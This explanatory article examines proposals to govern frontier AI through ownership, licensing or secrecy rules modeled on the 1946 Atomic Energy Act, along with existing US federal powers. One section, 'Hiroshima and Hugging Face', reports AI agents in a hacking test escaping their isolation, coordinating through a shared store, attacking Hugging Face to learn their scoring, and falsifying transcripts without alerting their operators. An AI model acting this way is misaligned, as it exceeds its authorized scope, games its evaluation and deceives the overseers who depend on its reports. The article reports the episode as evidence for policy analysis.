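# Proposals to govern frontier AI with a law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

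## What the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy a US government monopoly under civilian management. President Harry Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, and Congress replaced it in 1954. People often call it the McMahon Act, after its Senate sponsor, Brien McMahon of Connecticut. Since 2023, commentators, legal scholars and legislators have proposed government ownership, licensing or legally enforced secrecy for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of them name the 1946 Act as their model, some name only the commission it created, and some propose arrangements that merely resemble it.

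The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) made some disclosures of information punishable by death, but it left uranium mining open to private firms and exempted research from most of its licensing. In section 1, legislators wrote that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that any law on the subject would need revision from time to time.

### The fight over who would run it

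The Army, which ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb during the war, also helped draft the first peacetime bill, called May-Johnson after its House and Senate sponsors. On October 3, 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass it. Critics noticed that military officers could, in some circumstances, fill the two most powerful posts under the proposed commission. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Representative May at first allowed only one day of hearings, and Manhattan Project scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and elsewhere went to Washington to organize against the bill. Truman eventually withdrew his support. On December 20, McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, opposed the substitute. His reasons included its weak security provisions and the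 small role it gave the military, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*.

Both bills put the materials and the plants in the hands of a government commission. The quarrel was mostly about who would sit on that commission and how much scientists could say in public. The scientists got their civilians. On secrecy they did much worse. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry that the historian Alex Wellerstein started, describes last-minute changes that added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. (The museum's article concludes that restrictions on sharing knowledge were relaxed, which is hard to square with the text of the statute.)

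McMahon's first version of the bill left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Congress found it difficult to draw a line between the two, as Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information*. After news broke in early 1946 of Soviet espionage aimed at atomic information in the United States and Canada, Congress abandoned the distinction and controlled nearly all information of both kinds.

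### The Commission and its overseers

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Army on January 1, 1947. The president nominated its five full-time members, and the Senate confirmed them. After an initial two-year period, they served staggered five-year terms, and the president could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A general manager handled administration, and a committee of nine civilians advised on scientific and technical matters.

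The armed forces kept some influence over the AEC. A military officer had to head its Division of Military Application, and the AEC had to consult a Military Liaison Committee from the War and Navy Departments on anything the committee considered relevant to military uses. If the committee objected to something the AEC did or failed to do, it could take the objection to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy. Either secretary could then take it to the president, whose decision was final. The president also decided how much fissionable material to make each year, and the AEC could build bombs only with presidential consent, renewed at least annually.

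The act also created a congressional oversight committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from either chamber could belong to the same party. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill that dealt primarily with atomic energy went to it. The committee could also issue subpoenas and hire its own experts. Scientists who fought the May-Johnson bill had warned that a commission able to classify its own conduct would be nearly immune from outside criticism. A standing committee with a legal right to information partly addressed that concern, but the press and the public still had no way to check what the AEC told the committee.

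### Government ownership, private operation

The Act gave the AEC ownership of all fissionable material, existing or future, and of the plants that produced it. It defined fissionable material as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else the AEC found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. A laboratory that lawfully made fissionable material in its own research received compensation and could keep the material with permission, but could not own it. Private persons could not import or export fissionable material.

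Congress made the AEC the exclusive owner of all production facilities except research facilities that the AEC judged too small to yield enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". The duty to surrender ownership therefore began at a threshold of dangerous capability, for which the statute gave no figure.

Owning the plants did not mean staffing them. Section 4 authorized contracts under which private companies produced fissionable material in facilities that belonged to the AEC, an arrangement now usually called government-owned, contractor-operated. The terms were strict:

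- The contractor could not subcontract any of the work without the AEC's authorization.
- It had to file reports, accept frequent inspections and follow the AEC's safety and security rules.
- It had to agree in writing to keep every individual away from secret data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had looked into that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the AEC had given clearance.

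The 1946 Act allowed the state to hold title and set the rules while company employees did the work. In the AI debate, therefore, "a government monopoly" need not mean a civil-service laboratory that replaces the private sector.

Congress also told the AEC to fund outside research through contracts and loans, and to distribute enough fissionable material for "widespread independent research", always in amounts too small for a weapon. The act abolished patents on inventions useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, provided for compulsory licensing of some other patents at a reasonable royalty, and promised just compensation for what the government took. Owners of taken property who were dissatisfied with the AEC's figure could collect half of it at once and sue for the rest.

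### Licenses

The ownership rule largely excluded uranium and thorium, which the statute called source materials. Private companies could mine them, but nobody could transfer, receive or export the mined ore without an AEC license, unless the quantity was too small to matter. The AEC could also requisition supplies if it needed them, and Congress reserved deposits on public land for the government. Any firm building or selling equipment for producing fissionable material also needed a license, except for research.

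Industrial uses of atomic energy faced a much slower procedure under section 7. It worked as follows:

1. The AEC had to conclude that a particular nonmilitary use had become practical.
2. It then wrote a report to the president on the facts, on the likely social, political, economic and international effects, and on any further legislation it recommended.
3. The president sent the report to Congress with recommendations of his own.
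4. Ninety days had to pass while Congress was in session.
5. Only then could the AEC issue licenses for that use, provided that Congress had not prohibited them in the meantime.

Each license ran for a fixed period, and the AEC could revoke it at any time. Licenses could not be exclusive. If one threatened to foster a monopoly, the AEC had to refuse it or attach conditions, in consultation with the Attorney General. Licensees had to give the AEC any technical information it thought would help other companies enter the field. As written, the scheme was fairly pro-competitive. The political decision about a new use came before the technical decision about a given applicant.

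Section 7, however, barred any license for an activity that produced fissionable material in the process, outside the narrow exceptions for research and for the AEC's own plants. Because a reactor running on ordinary or lightly enriched uranium turns some of that uranium into plutonium, a private power station was close to impossible, regardless of what the AEC reported or how long Congress waited. Walker and Wellock (2010) write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the 1946 law did not allow private commercial use and created a "virtual Government monopoly". That seems to describe the law's effect correctly, even though its text contains a route to licenses. The working precedent for licensing private companies in a dangerous technology is therefore the 1954 Act.

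### Restricted Data

Section 10 created a category of information new to American law, Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", "the production of fissionable material", and "the use of fissionable material in the production of power". It excluded any data that the AEC determined could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

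Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, without any official decision, and stays secret until the government releases it. Under the ordinary classification system, information is open until an official decides that it should be secret. Specialists call Restricted Data "born classified" or "born secret", though neither phrase appears in the statute. Quist points out that the rule applies regardless of who did the work, so a private researcher with no government money can originate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it for lack of a clearance.

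The AEC used this reach against private parties. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and they complied. Because the magazine and the companies agreed to the AEC's requests, neither case tested how far the law extended. Practice has also departed from the pure theory. Regulations that the Department of Energy issued in 1998 require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally, and in writing, before the department treats privately generated information as Restricted Data. The first such decision came in 2001 and concerned a laser method of separating isotopes.

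The penalties in 1946 depended on the state of mind of the person who disclosed the data. Someone who intended to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment, but only if the jury recommended it. Someone who intended to give a foreign nation an advantage faced up to 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine. For someone who only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used for either purpose, the maximum was 10 years and $10,000. Section 10 set no punishment for other disclosures, and no prosecution could begin unless the Attorney General expressly directed it.

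Besides criminal punishment, section 16 allowed the AEC to ask a court for an order against anyone "about to engage" in a violation. The government could therefore try to stop a publication before it appeared, as it did in 1979 against the magazine *The Progressive* under the successor statute.

### What Congress changed in 1954

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* amended the 1946 Act by rewriting all of it, and reversed its policy on private industry. Walker and Wellock attribute the reversal mostly to Cold War competition and less to demand for electricity. Officials feared that Britain and, worse, the Soviet Union would pull ahead in civilian reactors. Companies had also complained at hearings in 1953 that they could make no progress without access to technical data.

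The 1954 Act let private firms build and own reactors under federal license. A utility first applied for a construction permit, which the AEC granted if it found the safety analysis acceptable. After construction, the utility applied for a license to load fuel and operate. The government still owned the fuel and lent it out. Congress had declared in the Act that federal title to such material was essential to national security, but it repealed that finding in August 1964, according to the U.S. Code (2010).

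The 1954 changes to secrecy were smaller. Restricted Data was kept and was still born secret, but the wording changed. The two versions are easy to confuse because the later one is in force. The U.S. Department of Energy's glossary entry, *Restricted Data*, follows the 1954 text, which writers on AI often quote as if it dated from 1946.

| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization" | "design, manufacture, or utilization" |
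| Material | production of "fissionable material" | production of "special nuclear material" |
| Energy | use of the material to produce "power" | use of the material to produce "energy" |
| Test for release | "without adversely affecting" defense and security | "without undue risk" to defense and security |

"Special nuclear material" is roughly the old fissionable material plus uranium enriched in the isotope 233. The word "design" looks like the most consequential addition for AI, since a model that helped a user with a bomb would presumably be supplying design information. The new test for release mattered more at the time. Quist calls the 1946 test severe and says that Congress intended the 1954 test to allow more declassification. In 1955 the AEC also began issuing permits that gave companies access to Restricted Data for civilian business. The AEC therefore released more secrets and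 let more people see those it kept, though the legal category barely changed.

The new Act also gave the AEC conflicting jobs: running the weapons program, promoting a private nuclear industry and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. In 1956, for example, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, and the AEC granted the construction permit despite the reservations of its own expert safety committee. Walker and Wellock judge that the AEC's preference for its military and promotional work gradually destroyed confidence in its safety regulation. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and divided its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025). A proposal for "an AEC for AI" has to specify which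 of these jobs the new body would do, because the AEC began as an owner and only later became a regulator of other people's plants.

### Ownership, licensing and secrecy

Proposals for AI draw on three instruments in the 1946 Act, and a legislature can adopt any of them without the others. Congress treated them separately in 1954, when it let private firms own reactors under a new licensing system but kept federal ownership of the fuel and left the legal category of Restricted Data almost unchanged.

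The 1946 act put nuclear material and the plants that produced it under government ownership. For AI, the nearest equivalents are data centers and model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A licensing law must define who needs a license, and AI proposals often do so by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Secrecy rules could cover the weights, the research behind them, or both. A drafter who wanted to keep the research secret would face McMahon's problem of separating basic science from the technical information that makes it dangerous.

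## Whether AI is enough like atomic energy to justify such a law

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that analysts have likened AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that the nuclear comparison seems to have prevailed. Few people who make it have the 1946 Act in mind. OpenAI's leaders have asked for a global regulator on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. Both proposals are very different from a domestic law about who may own a technology. To judge whether such a law suits AI, the useful comparison is between AI now and atomic energy in 1946, when the US government already had the bomb and the plants used to make it.

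### The case for the comparison

Proponents start from the possibility that AI could cause mass harm. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, Colonel Rob Maness (2026) treats AI as a threat to human existence and draws on nuclear weapons policy for ways to keep humans accountable. Experts describe dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks on key infrastructure. AI also has military value because governments would want some of these capabilities for themselves. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

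Some proponents name the 1946 Act itself. In *Who should hold the keys?*, Berger (2026) recounts an argument with Marshall Herskovitz, who offered the Act as a model for AI. Berger objected that nobody can write controls for something smarter than the people writing them. Herskovitz replied that private companies did much of the building in the 1940s too, but under federal control, and that the country still led the world. He is right about the contractors, but his point about the country's lead is weaker, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years after Truman signed the Act. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, also cites the Act, as the start of nearly 80 years of practice in protecting nuclear secrets.

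The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) makes the most detailed case that a state could control AI, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Training a frontier model requires enormous data centers, a lot of electricity and a steady supply of the newest chips. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A project of that size is hard to hide and very few organizations can pay for it, so a regulator could concentrate on the 5 to 10 biggest companies in the world.

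The chip industry is more concentrated than the nuclear supply chain, and by that measure AI is easier to control than nuclear material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, restricts trade in goods that have both civilian and weapons uses, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. Belfield compares training AI models with enriching uranium because both depend on an input that is difficult to produce and that governments could therefore regulate.

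He derives four institutions from the argument:

- **Domestic regulation.** Developers notify the government before any training run above a compute threshold (about 10^26 operations when he wrote). Over time they might also need a risk assessment, approval to train, audits of their data centers and approval to release.
- **An International AI Agency.** Like the IAEA, it sets standards, checks compliance and spreads the benefits.
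- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Its model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members do not export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that fail the agency's standards.
- **A US-led partnership.** Allied governments and private companies train frontier models together, roughly as several countries and Lockheed Martin developed the F-35 fighter.

Participants in each of them get access to chips as a reward. Belfield borrows mostly from the international nuclear regime, and his domestic regulation merely resembles the licensing in the 1954 Act.

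### Why Belfield stops short of a state monopoly

Belfield considers nationalization very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without paying would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. For decades, the US government has also had little interest or practice in running large state enterprises. Investors are already willing to spend tens of billions on frontier AI, and a government would probably rather use that money than replace it with public funds.

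He also has reasons that would apply even if the money were there. He ranks a private project, a national project and an allied project on seven properties, with 1 as the best rank. The national project comes first on security, because a state can impose strict vetting and physical protection. It comes last on three others: avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse by whoever runs it. Adding up the ranks gives 16 for the private project, 16 for the national one and 10 for the allied one. The equal weights are crude, and the rankings are one author's judgment on a question where he says the field has no consensus. Still, it is notable that someone so convinced that a state could control AI sees no clear gain from a state monopoly over private development. (He ranks his preferred option last on feasibility.)

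The objection that the government lacks the capacity to run AI development applies less to a law modeled on the 1946 Act than to a fully state-run project. Contractors ran the Atomic Energy Commission's plants, so the government did not have to find all the engineers itself. Under a similar law for AI, the government would still have to pay to acquire the companies' assets.

### Gibbons's critique

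Gibbons argues that three parts of the nuclear comparison have had too little scrutiny: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project as a frame for policy.

On command and control, Gibbons notes that the US president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. The head of a frontier AI company has a somewhat similar power to release a model that might eventually contribute to harming millions of people. Gibbons finds the comparison helpful to that extent, and points out that members of Congress have tried to limit the president's authority to launch first and that some other nuclear states involve more than one person in the decision. But a missile can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of an order, whereas a released model does damage later, when people use it for malicious ends. The nuclear world has no equivalent of giving the public a powerful general-purpose tool.

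The concentration of power is a stronger objection to government ownership than to licensing. If the government took over the models, the decision to release one could just move from a chief executive to a president. The 1946 Act likewise left the final decision on building bombs to the president. Under licensing, the company would still decide whether to release a model, but it would also need the government's approval. Secrecy would probably make the concentration worse, since fewer outsiders could see what the decision-makers were doing.

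Safety is the second weak point on her list, and Belfield's account of compute thresholds gives reason for caution about it. Regulators use training compute as a stand-in for danger because developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. But an engineer can calculate a good deal about a reactor from its design. A license based on one review before training would therefore be much weaker for AI than a construction permit was for a power plant, so Belfield wants tests during training and again before release.

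The third criticism concerns the Manhattan Project framing. The project was rushed and secret, and officials hid its wartime funding from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. Gibbons concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a race to build it. A drafter can agree with her and still borrow from the 1946 Act, because Congress passed it after the wartime rush was over. The Act's Restricted Data provisions are the most open to this criticism, because they carried wartime secrecy into peacetime.

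Many other critics focus on international bodies. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that nuclear analogies lead people to overestimate how well governments could work together to stop models from spreading. A domestic law has a narrower task, but LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

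### AI now and atomic energy in 1946

Most of the differences between the two technologies weaken one or two of the three instruments and leave the rest usable.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Frontier AI, 2026 | What the difference weakens most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | US government | Private companies | Ownership |
| Key input | Uranium and enrichment plants | Advanced chips | Little, while chips stay scarce |
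| Copying | Impossible for material | Easy for weights | Ownership and secrecy |
| Civilian users | Almost none | Over a billion | Ownership, and licensing use by use |
| Nearest rival | Three years from a first test | Months behind | Secrecy |
| Proof of danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | A break-in by AI agents | Ownership |

In 1946 the government was mostly legislating about its own property, since it had already paid for the bomb and the plants. Today's frontier models belong to private companies, and the data centers belong to those companies or their cloud partners. An ownership law for AI would have to begin with a huge purchase or seizure, which the 1946 Act did not. Licensing avoids this problem because it leaves ownership where it is. For secrecy, the difference is mainly that AI companies would have to adopt security rules, whereas the wartime laboratories already worked under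 them. Belfield says the strictest rules might involve citizenship requirements, intrusive background checks, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices. He expects them to hurt recruitment and slow down research. He also thinks companies are unlikely to adopt such rules unless the government requires their competitors to do the same, which is an argument for some kind of legal mandate.

The comparison with atomic energy holds up best for the scarce input, which for AI is advanced chips. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips made up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could control them without affecting ordinary computing. They also go out of date within a few years, and a developer that loses access to new ones soon falls behind. This helps licensing most, because a regulator can find the applicants.

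The 1946 Act could reach the entire American atomic program because the program was on American soil, but much of the chip supply chain is in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. Even if Congress took ownership of every data center in the country, the United States would still depend on foreign suppliers. After the war, it excluded Britain and Canada from its bomb program, though both had contributed research and scientists. If it tried the same with its chip-making allies, they could withhold equipment or start their own project, though Belfield thinks they would much rather join an American one.

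The analogy is also limited because chips might matter less in future. Belfield says his scenarios would lose much of their appeal if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Algorithms have kept improving, so a given level of ability takes less compute each year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall nearly as fast. A fixed compute threshold can identify the most advanced models for a while, but it will miss later models that are just as dangerous and need less compute to train.

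Government ownership would give much less control over model weights than it did over fissionable material, because any number of people can have the same weights. When the AEC had a kilogram of plutonium, nobody else could have it, so legal title went together with physical control. The government could own a model's weights in law while a thief ran an identical copy. Ownership could still give the government control over data centers.

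Nuclear knowledge was always easy to copy, as the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project showed, but a country that stole a bomb design still had to produce the fissile material, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product. Secrecy would thus have to provide protection that in 1946 came from the difficulty of obtaining uranium and building plants to process it, and one failure could be permanent. Licensing has the same problem once a developer publishes weights, because revoking the license does not retrieve the copies.

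In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson answer critics who regard AI as too intangible for nuclear-style controls by pointing out that computation takes space, time and energy, and that data centers need physical and digital protection much as nuclear plants do. They add that American controls on chip exports already resemble those on some nuclear equipment. Belfield similarly argues that training a model is a large industrial process that a government can watch, whatever is true of the finished model. These arguments support controls on training new models and on running a stolen model for millions of users. Such controls would do little to stop a small group with a copy of a model and a modest number of chips.

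More than a billion people use AI, whereas no nuclear power station existed when Congress passed the 1946 Act, and hardly anyone outside government or research could have noticed a monopoly. ChatGPT gained a million users in days and 100 million in months (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). A government that owned the frontier models would either supply an everyday service to much of the world or have to decide who else could supply it.

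Backovsky and Bryson object that nuclear technology also has many uses, including medicine, agriculture and law enforcement, and that the IAEA deals with all of them. That is a fair answer about the IAEA, but most of those uses developed under existing rules, whereas AI came into wide use before any such rules. The 1946 Act's slow procedure for approving each new kind of use would be unworkable for a technology that people already use for almost everything. Licensing developers is much more practical, as there are few of them. The National Interest (2025) prefers the 1954 Act as a nuclear precedent that leaves room for commerce. Secrecy about research and weights would barely affect most users, who reach a model through a company's website or app, but it would hurt the businesses and researchers who download open models.

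The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons when it passed the 1946 Act, but it has none in AI. The atomic monopoly ended about three years later, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. Chinese AI developers are some months behind the leading American companies, and they publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download. A law that made American research secret would also keep it from American scientists, while rivals continued with much of the same knowledge. The case for keeping the best models' weights secret is stronger, because stealing them could let a rival close that gap. Belfield noted that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the RAND research institute, so none could be expected to stop organized cybercriminals, let alone a state.

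Critics of licensing can argue that approvals would let China catch up. Belfield answers that the United States and its allies control the chips, and that a secure lead would give them time for testing. His argument depends on how well the export controls work. In 2024 he thought smuggling was relatively small and a Chinese supply chain of comparable quality was years if not decades away.

Close rivals make state ownership look more attractive to anyone who wants a national effort, but also make it riskier. Belfield argues that a country that feared an American government project and could not win the race would have to accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten coercive action such as cyberattacks or blockades. He thinks a project that included allies and companies would be less frightening, because the president could not easily plan a surprise move in secret. Backovsky and Bryson,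 among the stronger defenders of nuclear governance as a model, likewise want Washington to lead on AI policy without monopolizing it.

### Hiroshima and Hugging Face

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act one year after the bombing of Hiroshima, which had shown the danger by killing tens of thousands of people in a day. AI has produced nothing comparable, and the best-documented warning so far is a strange episode from July 2026.

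OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible because of flaws in the test, and agents that had received them began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test scored them. Agents also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR examined.

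Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). There was too much material for people to read, so METR had to rely heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes. The finer details are therefore less certain than the overall picture.

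The break-in is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its own agents, but weak evidence that AI could kill people on the scale of an atomic bomb. That gap weakens the case for government ownership most, because ownership would impose the largest cost and disruption on the public. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or even state ownership. If so, legislators can infer very little about the danger of AI from the fact that people are making such calls.

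Proponents can reply that waiting for an AI Hiroshima would defeat the purpose of the law. Backovsky and Bryson accept that nuclear governance developed slowly but say that AI governance cannot take as long. After the break-in, more than 100 companies signed a letter warning that the world had only a "limited window" to prepare for much worse cyberattacks. Belfield wants governments to produce the missing evidence through independent tests of each new model, which is a reason to start with licensing.

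Public ownership probably would not have prevented the incident. In 1946 Congress had to decide who should control the bomb, and it could assume that whoever held it would decide when to use it. By contrast, the agents at OpenAI acted against the wishes of the company that ran them. A government laboratory with the same model and flawed isolation would have been in the same position.

Licensing would have helped only if it applied to training, or to running powerful agents inside the company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a law that required approval only before release would not have covered it.

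Secrecy might have made it harder to learn from the incident. OpenAI brought in outside investigators and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and METR published its findings six weeks after the attack. Under a rule as broad as Restricted Data, a description of how the agents got out could have been secret as soon as METR wrote it.

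## What the government can already do without a new law

Federal agencies already hold several powers over AI developers, and in 2026 they began to use some of them. A new statute would be valuable only for what it adds to these powers. During the Biden administration, the Institute for Law & AI, in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, ranked eleven groups of such powers by how much they could contribute to a full system of oversight, in which the government would track and license advanced chips, the training of frontier models and their release. It concluded that existing law could support parts of this system but not all of it.

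### The Defense Production Act

The institute put the Defense Production Act (DPA) first. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private production for national defense. It has since widened the law's definition of "national defense" to cover many kinds of emergency.

Section 705 allows the president to demand information from companies. In 2023, President Biden used it to issue an order making developers of the largest models report on their training runs, their security for model weights and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but section 705 remains. The institute considered the public arguments against the order weak, but found the order unusual because earlier administrations had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of an industry, whereas Biden wanted reports indefinitely.

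Title I is stronger. The president can make a company accept government contracts and put them ahead of its other work, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities". The institute described how an aggressive administration might use these powers as a partial licensing system for training. The Commerce Department would allocate AI chips only to developers that met its requirements, or order developers that didn't meet them to prioritize less dangerous work. But no administration had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Officials used the priorities power during the COVID-19 pandemic to speed up production of masks and ventilators, but using Title I to hold production back would be new.

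The Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) that the president must also find the material scarce and essential to national defense. Advanced chips probably qualify. A finished model is harder to call scarce, since anyone who has the weights can copy them.

Section 708 gives competitors a defense against antitrust suits over agreements they make with the president's approval. AI companies could use it to adopt common safety standards or even to agree on a pause, but the government cannot force them to sign.

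None of this transfers ownership. The original DPA allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that authority lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The rest of the DPA also needs regular renewal, and most of it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), draft text for a stopgap law, would extend both the DPA and a law on sharing cyber threat information to December 11. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a stopgap extended the cyber law to that date, so the DPA extension probably passed with it. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a longer renewal, H.R. 7688, which would extend the DPA to 2031 but limit the priorities power to declared national emergencies,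 natural disasters and public health emergencies.

### Export controls, emergency powers and federal money

Export controls came second in the ranking, and they are the closest thing in current law to a license for AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that companies need its permission to export, either anywhere or to certain countries. The list can include software. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The bureau can impose a license requirement at once, without writing a regulation, by sending an individual company an "is informed" letter. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about certain chips bound for China and Russia.

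The controls generally exempt "published" software, meaning software that the public can get and pass on freely. This exemption helps the government avoid First Amendment challenges, but it also makes a company that keeps its AI model's weights on its own servers easier to control than one that posts them for anyone to download, even though posted weights can't be recalled.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president block or regulate transactions that involve a foreign country or national, after declaring an emergency that originates wholly or largely abroad. For instance, a president could forbid American developers to sell subscriptions overseas until their models passed a safety evaluation. The act exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights count. The act gives the president little control over an American company that sells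 only to Americans.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, an older emergency law, comes closer to allowing seizure. It lets the president close or take control of certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and could serve as navigational aids. That arguably includes a data center, if the AI running there can help someone navigate. The institute said that no president has ever used the section and doubted that courts would accept a whole program of AI oversight based on it.

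The government can also attach conditions to its money. Courts let the president set terms for federal contracts under a lenient test, which requires a "reasonably close nexus" between the terms and economical and efficient procurement. A clause in every AI contract could forbid the contractor from publishing an advanced model that had not passed a review. Congress would probably have to set the conditions for grants. A company can avoid these conditions by refusing federal funds, unless the government also bars its contractors from dealing with companies that ignore them. The institute called such a ban novel and aggressive but thought it would likely survive in court.

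The Federal Trade Commission, fifth in the ranking, has made companies delete models they built with illegally collected data. But it is a consumer protection agency and has little experience with threats such as weapons development.

### The current Atomic Energy Act and AI outputs

The institute ranked the Atomic Energy Act lower, as somewhat unlikely to become the basis of a licensing regime. The Act's rules on Restricted Data are still in force. Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that these rules may already cover some AI models.

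The argument relies on the 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had written it after interviewing scientists and government employees. The Department of Energy conceded that the material was publicly available but argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had published together. With some apprehension, the judge granted a preliminary injunction against publication. A language model also combines public material, so its instructions for building a nuclear bomb could be Restricted Data even if its developer never had access to a secret document.

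To punish a developer, the government would have to show that the developer had at least a "reason to believe" the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think a court might infer this from how dangerous the information is, especially if the developer had warned of such risks in public. That would give companies a reason to say less about what their models can do. The government can also act before any harm occurs. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs, and the Attorney General can seek an injunction.

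How much of a model is secret may depend on how the developer distributes it. If people can extract bomb designs from published weights, the weights, or the part of them that contains the designs, might be "born secret" from the moment training put the information there. If a company keeps the weights private and filters the model's answers, perhaps only the answers it blocks are secret. The rule would therefore matter most for open models.

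Zhang and Henderson see a "high chance" of liability for a model that gives out such information. That seems too confident, because the theory depends largely on one trial judge's preliminary order, which binds no other court. The 1998 rule on privately generated information is another obstacle. It requires a personal decision by the Energy Secretary or the deputy, which suits a single laser method much better than a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day.

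Even if the theory is right, it covers only nuclear content. A model that helps someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid might not contain any Restricted Data. A developer that managed to remove the nuclear knowledge from a model could release the rest of the model.

The institute described a way to stretch the law further. The Department of Energy could issue regulations declaring that any model that fails certain safety criteria is likely to be capable of producing Restricted Data, and so needs a permit. This would turn a nuclear secrecy law into a general licensing requirement for AI. The institute expected serious First Amendment objections, and thought it might be hard to prove in advance that a developer had reason to expect the harm.

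Zhang and Henderson have their own doubts about controlling information this way. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. They suggest that if AI lets the average person do the same, governments might do better to focus on later steps toward a weapon. They also warn that the federal law could override state rules on nuclear risks from AI, including parts of bills like California's SB 1047 of 2024.

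### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

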